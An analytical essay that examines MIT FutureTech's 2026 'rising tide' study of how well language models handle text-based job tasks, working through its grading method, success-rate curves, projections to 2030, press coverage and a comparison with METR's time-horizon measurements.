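# Competing readings of MIT FutureTech's "rising tide" study of AI and work tasks

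## What the study measured and found

In April 2026, the research group MIT FutureTech released a survey in which experienced workers graded AI answers to thousands of text-based job tasks. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) presented the results as reassurance that AI will not replace workers en masse. Krainer's newsletter post for investors, *AI* (2026), cited the study as a further sign that AI may not live up to its hype.

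*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that read and produce text. It concluded that these models are improving quickly and broadly, with little sign of sudden surges on particular tasks. The April version drew on about 17,000 grades and the July revision on more than 60,000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and an unnamed "technology company" funded the research. Both readings above rest on a few percentages from the April version, and what those percentages mean depends on which tasks were in the survey, which models answered them and what counted as success.

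### Two shapes of progress

The study examines both the speed and the shape of AI progress. One possible shape is a "crashing wave", in which a narrow set of tasks passes quickly from near-certain failure to near-certain success while the rest barely change. One argument for expecting this is that errors accumulate over the steps of a task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. It will finish a ten-step task on about 90% of attempts, a hundred-step task on 37% and a thousand-step task almost never. If a newer model makes a tenth as many errors per step, success on the ten-step task rises by only about nine points, but success on the hundred-step task jumps from 37% to 90%, with little warning for workers whose jobs consist of hundred-step tasks.

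In a rising tide, success improves by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, quotes the study's lead author, Matthias Mertens, as saying that in a crashing wave "a few people suddenly get knocked over", whereas the survey shows "the water rising around everyone, step by step". The paper treats the two patterns as ends of a continuum, so the question is where real work falls between them. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's announcement of the April version, contrasts the paper's answer with evidence of rapid surges from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

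### From job descriptions to graded answers

The study took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. O\*NET holds 18,786 task statements, many of them physical. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge for each statement whether a text-only LLM could save a worker of average skill at least 10% of the time the task takes, at equal quality. Of these statements, 11,768 (62.6%) passed. The threshold is deliberately low, so that it keeps tasks in which text is only part of the work as well as tasks that consist of writing. The survey's results don't apply to the 7,018 statements that failed.

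O\*NET statements are too general to serve as test questions. "Train people in computer system use", for example, doesn't specify which people or which system. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, therefore wrote six concrete scenarios for each task, each at most about 150 words long and at the level of an experienced worker. It also checked that each scenario represented a meaningful portion of the original task, required only text, and contained all the information needed to solve it. After up to ten attempts per task, 232 tasks still lacked enough valid scenarios and were excluded, leaving 11,536 tasks and 69,216 scenarios. The July version reports grades for 12,078 of those scenarios, covering 6,648 tasks.

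Every scenario had to be self-contained, so each one supplies the information needed to do the task. In an office, finding the relevant figures or learning from a colleague what the client wants is often a large part of the job. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves out work that depends on opening and editing files, moving through software, or going back and forth with other people.

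The researchers collected answers from 41 LLMs released between June 2023 and August 2025. These ranged from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, among the strongest systems of mid-2025, to models small enough to run on a laptop. Each model received the same prompt at default settings and could write at most 700 words. The researchers did not tune the prompt to any model, so a user who refined the wording or asked for a second draft might have got better results.

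The graders came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each grader picked a familiar task and confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative, or received another if it was not. They then graded answers from five models, without being told that the answers came from AI. Only one person graded the five answers to each scenario, so each answer has a single grade.

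Mertens and colleagues then discarded data from people who failed attention checks, gave nearly the same mark to everything, rushed through the pages or contradicted themselves. They removed about 35% of the data collected for the April sample. Even *Rising Tides*, a newsletter essay critical of the study's framing, praises this part of the work.

Graders also estimated how long the task would take a person. This estimate, not the model's running time, is the "task duration" used in the central finding. Nearly all graders gave it after reading the AI answers. Most tasks fell between one and ten hours, with a median of 2.75 hours in the July version and a range from under a minute to over a week. The 700-word limit applied to all of them, including a week-long task to design a nine-month leadership programme.

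### What counted as success

Graders marked each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would receive it.

| Score | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful | The answer needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful with edits | The answer helps, but a worker has to revise it |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | Usable as delivered; meets the task's minimum requirements |
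| 8 | Average-worker quality | Usable as delivered; comparable to an average worker's output |
| 9 | Superior quality | Usable as delivered; better than an average worker's output |

The study's main measure counts a score of 7 or more as a success. An answer that saves a worker hours but needs one correction scores at most 6, so it counts as a failure. In this respect, the standard is stricter than "minimally sufficient" suggests, because the study is about automation, where nobody revises the output, rather than assistance.

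One of the short tasks, which would take a person about five minutes, shows what separates a pass from a fail. A restaurant's till system has gone down, and the worker must write three separate checks for a table of five. Food carries 8% tax and alcohol 10%; appetisers are half price before 6 p.m.; the manager has waived the charge for one dish; one guest has a $15 gift card; and two of the checks share a $12 plate of calamari. Each of those two checks should include $3 for the calamari, which is half of the half-price plate. The paper's example of a bad answer put $6 on each, overcharging each by $3.24 with tax, although the rest of the arithmetic was right. The good answer gave totals of $59.84, $8.76 and $9.84.

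Longer tasks leave more to the grader's judgement. One scenario asked for a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel within a budget of 760 labour hours. The bad answer included no count of the hours to support its claim that the schedule kept to the budget. The good one listed every shift, and the shifts add up to the 514 hours stated at the top. A grader can check such a roster with some patience. A plan for a leadership programme has no comparable total to check, so the mark reflects whether the plan looks like something a manager would accept.

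### The curve

To find out how success varies with task length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the grades, using log-odds instead of percentages. A success rate of 60% means six successes for every four failures, or odds of 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. Log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, and positive when success is more likely. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line drawn on this scale never predicts a success rate above 100% or below zero.

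For all 41 models together, the July version gives:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(duration in minutes)

The term log₁₀ is 1 for ten minutes, 2 for a hundred and 3 for a thousand, i.e., it goes up by one whenever duration grows tenfold. A ten-minute task therefore has log-odds of 1.02 − 0.27 = 0.75. That corresponds to odds of about 2.1 to 1, or a success rate of 68%. At 100 minutes the log-odds are 0.48 and the rate is 62%. At 1,000 minutes, roughly two working days, they are 0.21 and 55%. (Minutes are an inferred unit, but a fairly safe one. At the median duration of 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, the formula then yields 60%, which matches the average in the data. With hours as the unit it would yield 71%.)

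The rising-tide finding is largely that the slope, −0.27, is so close to zero. Near the average success rate, the models succeed about 6.6 percentage points less often on a task ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues adjusted for the graders' demographics, for occupation and for differences between models, the slope was even flatter, between −0.17 and −0.25.

The table below shows why a flat curve should produce gradual change. It compares the survey's curve with an invented one that is ten times as steep and passes through the same point at 100 minutes. The table then adds 2 to the log-odds on both curves, which is more than five years of improvement at the pace the April version estimated.

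| Task duration | Survey's curve, before and after | Invented steep curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% → 94% | 96% → 99% |
| 100 minutes | 62% → 92% | 62% → 92% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% → 90% | 10% → 45% |
| 10,000 minutes | 49% → 87% | 1% → 5% |

On the survey's curve, every row gains between 26 and 39 points. On the steep curve, which illustrates the crashing wave, the middle rows gain a lot, while the ten-minute tasks had almost nothing left to gain and the longest remain out of reach. A second improvement of the same size would take the 1,000-minute tasks from 45% to 86%.

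Real progress looks like the left-hand column only if the curve keeps its slope as it rises. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 for frontier models (the best performers of their period) from 2023–24 and −0.28 for those from 2025, with the curve moving up almost in parallel. The slope differed more by model size, at −0.32 for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and −0.23 for smaller ones, so the large models' advantage was greatest on short tasks and shrank as tasks grew longer. The parallel shift comes from newer generations of models, and the time series behind it runs only from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

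Some of the flatness may come from measurement. The graders' durations are estimates, and random error in them biases the fitted slope toward zero. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the grades is unlikely to bias their results materially, but random misgrading also flattens a curve of this type. The order in which graders saw the models' answers mattered a little too. About three quarters of the grades in the April sample came from a period when all graders saw the models in a fixed order. The slope for that period was −0.34, which is already shallow, and it was shallower still, at −0.22, after the researchers adopted the better procedure of randomising the order.

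The paper also suggests an interpretation of the slope, although the results do not depend on it. Suppose that a task contains a chain of critical steps, any of which can spoil the outcome, and that the number of these steps grows with duration T in proportion to T^γ. Suppose also that the number of steps a model can take before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope then equals −γ/σ. The curve can therefore be flat because longer tasks contain few extra critical steps (small γ), which seems plausible for a training plan or a status presentation, or because success depends mostly on things other than length (large σ). The pooled slope does not distinguish between these explanations.

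### The averages, and what they pool

Across all models and scenarios in the July version, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were superior. Each figure includes the ones after it, so about 10% of answers scored exactly 7 and about 23% scored exactly 8. "Minimally sufficient" is therefore a poor description of the typical answer that reached that threshold, since five in six of those answers were also at least as good as an average worker's.

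These are shares of answers, although news reports speak of the share of tasks that AI "can do". A success rate of 60% could mean that models always succeed on 60% of tasks and never on the others, or that they succeed six times in ten on every task. An employer would find these two situations very different. Mertens warns, in Murray, against taking the success rates to mean that a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today". One reason is that the scenarios are self-contained, whereas in practice the information may be incomplete, hard to bring together, or subject to regulation.

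The 60% figure also averages results across models of very different quality. Of the 41 models, 16 date from 2023 or 2024, and 21 have 100 billion parameters or fewer. They include Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about one billion parameters. Mertens and colleagues chose this spread to compare model sizes and generations. As a result, the average does not describe the performance of any system that an organisation would have chosen for demanding work in 2025.

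The frontier figure is a better guide than the pooled one to what leading models can do. On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, frontier models went from roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to just above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The pooled formula gives 62% for the same duration, at least eight points below the latest frontier figure. The frontier figure is also an average over several systems, so the single best model may have done better. The group for the third quarter of 2025 has ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as lighter models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

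### Differences between kinds of work

O\*NET groups occupations into job families, and in the July version the average success rate ranges from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The survey's exclusion of purely physical tasks helps explain this order. It left only the text-based side of a repairer's job, which Axios illustrates with troubleshooting and documentation, so the 69% rate means that models often write this material acceptably. Legal work is mostly text, and much of what makes it difficult remained in the survey.

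The highest and lowest figures deserve less weight than those in the middle because they rest on few observations. In the April version, the same two families stood at 46.8% (legal, 250 graded answers) and 72.5% (repair, 120 graded answers). With five answers per scenario, those figures come from only 50 legal scenarios and 24 repair scenarios. Both moved toward the average as the sample grew, as one would expect if part of the original spread was chance. The large families were closer together in April, with management at 52.7%, computer and mathematical occupations at 55.9%, and office and administrative support at 63.2%, each based on more than 1,800 answers.

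The slope varies between families too. In the July version, about half of them show a measurable decline with duration, between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points for a tenfold increase. In the others, the slope is not distinguishable from zero. In the April version, slopes were generally flat with one exception, personal care and service, at −0.93. In the larger July sample, no family with a measurable decline has a slope steeper than −0.39.

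### The figures that commentators saw

Most of the public discussion began with the April version, whose headline numbers differ from those above. In it, frontier models succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024 and on about 65% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, success rates on most text-based tasks would reach 80–95% by 2029, again at the minimally sufficient level. (In July, Mertens and colleagues extended the projection to 2030 and put it at 88–97%.)

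Press reports left out some of the study's qualifications. Bove (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that AI models "scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks" as of late 2025. The statement omits the length of the tasks and the restriction to frontier models, and it gives the score as 7 rather than at least 7. Axios also reported the rise from 50% to 65% without the task length.

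A reader who sets the two versions side by side might also conclude that AI did better in July, with 70% in place of 65%. The models are the same 41, however, and the July figure refers to shorter tasks. The April version's own equation for frontier models makes it possible to put the two on an equal footing:

log-odds of success = 0.650 − 0.387 × log₁₀(duration in minutes) + 0.369 × (years from January 2023 to the model's release)

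For a model released in mid-2025, the study gives about 66% on a three-and-a-half-hour task and about 69% on a one-and-a-half-hour task. Most of the apparent improvement between April and July therefore comes from using a shorter task for the headline figure.

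## The authors' reading: several years to prepare, few tasks left out

In the July version, Mertens and colleagues call the rising tide a "double-edged sword". Because AI has improved steadily on tasks of all lengths, they expect governments, firms and workers to have several years to prepare. But they also expect workers to find little safety in moving to other text-based tasks, because AI is improving at those too.

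The second inference has received less attention, even from MIT. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, an article on the April version from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass calls the pattern "ultimately good news" because it leaves time to adapt. In Murray's article on the July version, Mertens says, "The key point is that this gives us time." Neither article mentions the difficulty of switching tasks.

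### How far a worker could move

Switching to longer tasks would gain a worker little time. In the July version of the study, the doubling time is 2.7 months, meaning that a frontier model released 2.7 months after another one matches its success rate on tasks twice as long. A tenfold increase in task length is about 3.3 doublings, so at that pace a worker who gave up one-hour tasks for ten-hour tasks would face the same AI success rate about nine months later.

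Changing fields would help somewhat more. In the July version, frontier models' log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year. Repair and legal work, the job families with the highest and lowest success rates, are 0.81 apart in log-odds, or about two years of progress. Between two families with more observations, management and office support, the April figures imply a gap of little more than a year. Murray infers that the window for adaptation is wider in some domains than in others, which is true, but the differences are small for someone planning a career. (These conversions assume that each family improves at the overall frontier pace.)

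Mertens's comparison with a beach conveys this breadth. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech and co-authored the study, gave a longer version at an event recorded in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). In his version, as the water rises, some people are waist-deep while others have only wet ankles. Those in deeper water should already be worried and the rest still have time, but everyone can see how deep the water is around them.

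Thompson's version adds that occupations sit at different depths, which implies that people can tell where their own occupation stands. There is less evidence for this than for the general pattern. Thompson said the test was whether "whole big occupations" are disappearing, but the central test compares tasks of different lengths, and the time trend pools all occupations. An occupation could therefore depart from the trend for a while without changing the overall result much.

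### What changed between April and July

Both versions test the same models, so none of the differences below reflects newer AI.

| | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| O\*NET tasks | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Slope, all models | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Yearly gain of frontier models, in log-odds | 0.369 | 0.411 |
| Doubling time | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
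| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Projected success, minimally sufficient | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The doubling time shows the most dramatic change, and it is the easiest figure to misread. It depends on two quantities: how fast the curve rises and how steeply it falls with task length. Doubling a task's duration raises its log₁₀ by 0.301, so in months:

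doubling time = 12 × 0.301 × (size of the slope) ÷ (yearly gain in log-odds)

With the April figures for frontier models, a slope of −0.387 and a yearly gain of 0.369, this gives 3.8 months. Changing only the yearly gain, to 0.411, would give 3.4 months. The rest of the drop to 2.7 months comes from a flatter slope. On a flat curve, a slight rise in the success rate lets a model match its old rate on much longer tasks, so the doubling time can be very short even if few additional answers succeed. Mertens and colleagues made this point in April and said they preferred to measure progress by the change in success rates.

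By that measure, progress looks only a little faster in July. The failure rate is the share of answers that are not at least minimally sufficient. In the April version, the researchers compared their curve's failure rate for December 2024 with its rate a year later and calculated how long the rate would take to halve. The result is a range because the halving time varies with task length.

Most of the increase from 80–95% to 88–97% comes from projecting to 2030 instead of 2029, so it doesn't show a sharp change in outlook. One more year at the April pace adds 0.369 to the log-odds, which raises 80% to about 85% and 95% to about 96%. The rest comes from the revised yearly gain, which is 0.042 higher than before. Over the six years from mid-2024 to mid-2030, that adds about 0.25, enough to reach 88% and 97%.

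Mertens and colleagues also cut two qualifications from the end of the April abstract, so the July version ends with the projection. The first was that near-perfect success would take several more years, as would comparable success at superior quality. The second was that the economic effects could take substantially longer because organisations would first have to adopt AI, which the paper itself still discusses. They also changed "LLMs" to "frontier LLMs" in the projection, and they now call rising tides the primary form of "AI progress" instead of "AI automation". These two wording changes make the claim more exact, since the projection uses only the leading models and the study measured what models can do.

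The body of the July text puts new emphasis on how broadly AI affects work tasks. The April text, which most commentators read, already warned that a rising tide could be disruptive if it came quickly and that gradual change is "not inherently protective", but it did not discuss whether workers could move to less affected work. The July text is therefore less reassuring about workers' options.

### How the projection works

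To project a success rate, Mertens and colleagues take its level in the second quarter of 2024, convert it to log-odds, add the yearly gain for each year that passes, and convert the result back to a percentage. The projection is a straight line in log-odds, so in percentages it follows an S-curve that rises slowly near zero, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

The bend at the top is easiest to see in terms of odds. Adding 0.411 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. If a model succeeds half the time, its odds go from 1 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, and its success rate rises from 50% to 60%. If it already succeeds 95% of the time, its odds go from 19 to 1 to about 29 to 1, and its success rate rises by less than two points. For a success rate p, written as a fraction, the yearly gain is approximately

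0.411 × p × (1 − p)

This comes to ten percentage points at 50%, fewer than four at 90% and less than half a point at 99%.

Mertens and colleagues reported in April that most of the survey's tasks had success rates of about 40% to 70%. The table applies the July version's yearly gain to both ends of this range and to a task in between.

| Second quarter of | Task starting at 40% | Task starting at 60% | Task starting at 70% |
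|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 2026 | 60% | 77% | 84% |
| 2028 | 78% | 89% | 92% |
| 2030 | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| 2035 | 98% | 99% | More than 99% |

The row for 2030 comes close to the published 88–97% and shows that this range runs from harder to easier tasks under a single assumed pace of progress. Its ends are not pessimistic and optimistic forecasts, because the range doesn't measure how wrong the assumed pace might be.

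Near-perfect success comes late because the last few percentage points are slow to gain. At the July pace, a task takes about 5.3 years to go from 50% to 90%, and another 5.8 years to go from 90% to 99%. An organisation that can accept one bad answer in ten would therefore have AI that meets its standard years before one that can accept only one in a hundred. This delay makes up most of the window that the authors describe, which is why they expect the window to be longest in work with little tolerance for errors. It gives less protection to workers whose employers already accept a fair number of mistakes or can catch them easily.

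For the two higher grades, the July version also projects that frontier models will reach success rates of 85–96% at the level of an average worker and 78–91% at superior quality by 2030. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035.

These ranges are surprisingly close. In the July data for all models, the success rate at the minimally sufficient level was 33 points higher than at the superior level. By 2030 the projected gap is six to ten points. The S-curve explains part of the narrowing, because success at the lower level levels off while success at the higher level is still rising steeply. Newer models also gained slightly more at the stricter standards. In the April data, on a task of median length, 2025 models outperformed older ones by about 0.33 in log-odds at the minimally sufficient level and about 0.39 at the superior level.

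Employers who insist on superior work may not have to wait much longer than other employers. The July projection for superior work in 2030 is not far below the April projection for minimally sufficient work in 2029. The April abstract described the delay as "several additional years", which now looks a little long.

### Why the authors call it an upper bound

All these dates depend on the assumption that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Mertens and colleagues regard that as a fast scenario and describe the results as an upper bound. Developers have already increased the computing power behind frontier models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and physical limits may increasingly constrain the hardware.

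At the Brookings event, Thompson attributed about 80% of recent improvement in frontier models to computing power. Thompson compared this to a car industry moving from the Model T to a Lexus to a Ferrari, where the cars get better every year but so much of the improvement comes from paying more that it can't go on indefinitely. On current trends, Thompson expected the cost of scaling to become unsustainable within three to seven years.

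Counting from June 2026, when Thompson spoke, that means between 2029 and 2033. The earliest date is near the end of the projection to 2030, so if Thompson is right, rising costs are a stronger reason to doubt near-perfect performance in 2035 than to doubt 88–97% in 2030. Thompson also said at the event that chips and algorithms were improving "pretty quickly", which somewhat weakens the paper's other two reasons for expecting a slowdown.

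The term "upper bound" is also stronger than the method justifies. It would be accurate if progress could only continue at its current rate or slow down, but the data do not exclude an acceleration. The trend comes from models released over little more than a year, and the projection extends it for almost five years. If the yearly gain doubled, a task would go from 50% to 90% in under three years instead of more than five, even if the curve stayed as flat as it is now.

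This matters for the authors' first inference, because the shape of progress and its speed support different conclusions. A flat curve means that AI's success on one task is informative about its success on others, so people get a warning. How long they then have to adapt depends on the yearly gain. Mertens combines the two conclusions in Murray: "Because the change is gradual, there is a window to adapt." The evidence that people will get a warning is considerably better than the evidence for a window of any particular length.

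The choice of curve adds some uncertainty to the projections for high success rates. In April, Mertens and colleagues repeated the projection with another formula, which corresponds to fatal errors occurring at a steady or smoothly changing rate during a task, and got similar results. But they cautioned that other formulas could give materially different dates for reaching specific thresholds. Few of the observed success rates are near 95%, so the data can't show which formula is right at that level.

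### What the window is for

Asked at Brookings how slow-moving regulators could keep up with AI, Thompson said they should mostly work out where the trend leads and write rules for that, rather than try to respond in real time. For instance, rising costs will encourage developers to distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and regulators can plan for this. Thompson suggested that policymakers and businesses treat occupations the same way. If AI's work in an occupation still needs correcting but improves a little each year, they can start planning a transition for some of its workers.

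That advice suits a change that leaves several years to prepare, but it is harder to tell workers what to prepare for when few tasks are left out. When the moderator asked which skills students should learn, Thompson said the effects do not single out particular sectors clearly enough to say. Borrowing from the economist Hal Varian, Thompson tentatively suggested working next to whatever AI is getting good at. Someone might use AI's much better predictions of protein shapes to answer medical questions, for example. The survey offers little help in finding such opportunities within text-based work, because success rates differ so little between kinds of task.

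Many jobs also contain tasks that language models can't do at all, and Mertens told Murray that work is therefore "more likely to be reorganized between humans and AI" than to disappear one whole occupation at a time. Thompson described an insurer that tried to have AI estimate the cost of car damage from photographs. The AI could not match human quality, so the company had it fill in a form and an employee correct its mistakes, such as taking glare for a broken windscreen. The process became eight to ten times as efficient. The survey would have counted the AI's output as a failure, so AI can change a job even when its success rate is low.

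Thompson was more worried about places that depend on a single service, such as a city that answers customer enquiries in English for companies abroad. AI could undercut most people's work there at about the same time, whereas a large economy such as the United States would have winners as well as losers and might be able to redistribute some of the gains.

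## MIT's announcement: a challenge to METR's account of sudden gains

The study's case for a window of several years depends on AI reaching tasks gradually. When MIT FutureTech announced the study on 6 April 2026, its headline said that the research "overturns" a prior view of how AI could overtake human workers. The announcement mentions a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but the evidence it challenges is METR's. It describes METR's work as showing that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". MIT FutureTech concludes that such sudden gains, which it calls crashing waves, are "the exception, not the rule".

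"Crashing wave" is MIT's term. METR presented the same result as a smooth trend, and both descriptions fit the data.

### How METR measures progress

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 were single decisions that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems set at eight hours each. In one nine-minute task, the model had to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In one eight-hour task, it had to speed up a program for testing trading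 strategies, with the goal of making it thirty times faster.

Most of the durations came from timing people. Professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and Kwa and colleagues averaged the times of the successful ones. Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times. On all but the shortest tasks, the models worked as agents, able to run commands, look at the results and try something else. A program scored the outcome.

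For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the same type that MIT later used:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a margin of error of about a fifth, and the trend may have sped up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the long-run pace continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

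AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer near the horizon. A worker whose tasks are all the same length therefore sees a surge in AI's success rate as the horizon passes that length, even though a researcher who plots the horizon sees steady growth.

METR has updated these figures several times. In January 2026, METR (2026) combined results from a larger set of tasks with its older estimates for early models and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. By May, the new set was also too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder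 tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more secure than the horizons themselves. In a pseudonymous post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

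### Two slopes

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got −1.08, compared with −0.27 in their own survey. The table below shows what each slope predicts for a model that succeeds 60% of the time on a 100-minute task. The third row uses a slope for one model in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, all models (−0.27) | 66% | 60% | 53% |
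| METR's data, MIT's re-estimate (−1.08) | 82% | 60% | 34% |
| METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone (−2.33) | 94% | 60% | 13% |

If a model's performance followed the MIT curve, a manager who knew how well it handled a ten-minute task would have a fair idea of how it would do on a two-day task, but the same estimate would be badly wrong if performance followed Claude's curve.

The slope for Claude follows from two horizons that METR published, 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Between them, the log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.39 while task length falls by a factor of about 3.9, or 0.59 on the log₁₀ scale. Dividing 1.39 by −0.59 gives a slope of about −2.3. The slope for GPT-5 is similar, at about −1.9, based on the METR horizons that tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes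 at 80%.

Both slopes are roughly twice as steep as the −1.08 that MIT used for comparison, probably because −1.08 comes from a single curve fitted to many models. METR's models range from GPT-2, which could not do anything that takes a person more than a minute, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model's curve is steep, but the curves drop at very different durations, so the pooled curve falls more gradually. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each model in the MIT study, but with few exceptions these were not systematically steeper than the pooled curve. The difference between the two studies is therefore larger for individual models than the difference between −0.27 and −1.08.

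### Why a shorter doubling time does not mean faster progress

MIT's doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than METR's 3.6, and in April Mertens and colleagues placed their rate at the upper end of existing estimates. A doubling represents much less improvement on a flat curve than on a steep one, so the shorter doubling time does not show that the survey found faster progress.

Suppose that a model succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, and a newer model succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks. How far the success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% depends on the slope. The newer model's rate is 52% with MIT's slope for frontier models (−0.31), 58% with a slope of −1.08, and 67% with Claude's slope.

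In the April version of the study, frontier models' success rate on three-to-four-hour tasks rose from 50% to 65%. Over the same period, the length of task they could complete half the time grew to a week. A worker with three-hour tasks would have seen the AI produce about one more usable answer in every seven attempts, even though the growth in task length sounds like a transformation of office work.

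The July results for superior quality point the same way. At that standard the doubling time is only 1.6 months, yet the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimally sufficient level. Mertens and colleagues write that progress is "even faster" at the higher standards, which is true of the doubling times but not of the halving times. (Failures are also more common at the higher standard, so halving them takes a larger improvement.)

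The yearly gain in log-odds allows a fairer comparison with METR. Rearranging the formula for the doubling time gives:

yearly gain = size of the slope × 0.301 ÷ doubling time in years

An increase from 10% to 90% success is a rise in log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, or about 4.4. Dividing 4.4 by the yearly gain in log-odds gives the number of years that increase would take for a task of fixed length. The years in the next table are calculated from the two teams' slopes and doubling times, assuming both stay constant. Neither team published these figures.

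| Slope and pace | Slope | Doubling time | Yearly gain | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, frontier models, July version | −0.31 | 2.7 months | 0.41 | 10.7 |
| METR, MIT's slope estimate, 2025 pace | −1.08 | 7.0 months | 0.56 | 7.8 |
| METR, MIT's slope estimate, November 2026 pace | −1.08 | 3.6 months | 1.08 | 4.1 |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, 2025 pace | −2.33 | 7.0 months | 1.21 | 3.6 |
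| METR, GPT-5's slope, November 2026 pace | −1.88 | 3.6 months | 1.88 | 2.3 |

The first row would be about 12 years with the all-model slope of −0.27, but the 2.7-month doubling time should be paired with the frontier slope. The last row assumes that the newest models' curves are as steep as GPT-5's.

With a steeper slope, the horizon needs fewer doublings to raise a task from 10% to 90% success. On Claude's curve, a task with 10% success is about 77 times as long as one with 90% success, so the horizon must double just over six times to close that gap. With a slope of −1.08, it must double more than 13 times. With MIT's frontier slope, it must double 47 times, which corresponds to a far wider range of durations than real jobs contain.

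For the same reason, the 10.7-year figure in the first row is a measure of speed, not a forecast for a typical task. Most of the survey's tasks were already midway through the progression in 2024.

Observed success rates, which can be compared without using a slope, also suggest that AI improved faster on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, or about 17 points a year. The April version of the MIT study reported gains of 8 to 11 points a year. The comparison is rough because the periods and models differ.

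How sudden the gains would feel depends heavily on which METR figures one uses. At the pace in the last row, a task could go from 28% to 72% success in a year, and an employer who tried AI once and gave up would soon have an outdated view of it. At MIT's pace, the task would go from 45% to 55%. With MIT's estimate of METR's slope and the 2025 pace, it would go from 43% to 57%, which is too small a change to call a crash. The evidence for waves in METR's data therefore comes from the steep curves of individual models and the recent acceleration, and the −1.08 that MIT quotes understates that evidence.

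### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues considered whether METR's very short tasks could explain the steep curve. Nearly all recent models can pick out a password file, for example, and a cluster of near-certain successes at one end might make the whole curve look steep. But leaving out the shortest tasks barely changed the slope, from −1.08 to −0.99.

A later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), supports them on this point. It fitted a flexible curve relating human time to AI difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. About nine in ten of the MIT tasks take at least half an hour, so most fall in the range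 where METR's tasks do get steadily harder with length.

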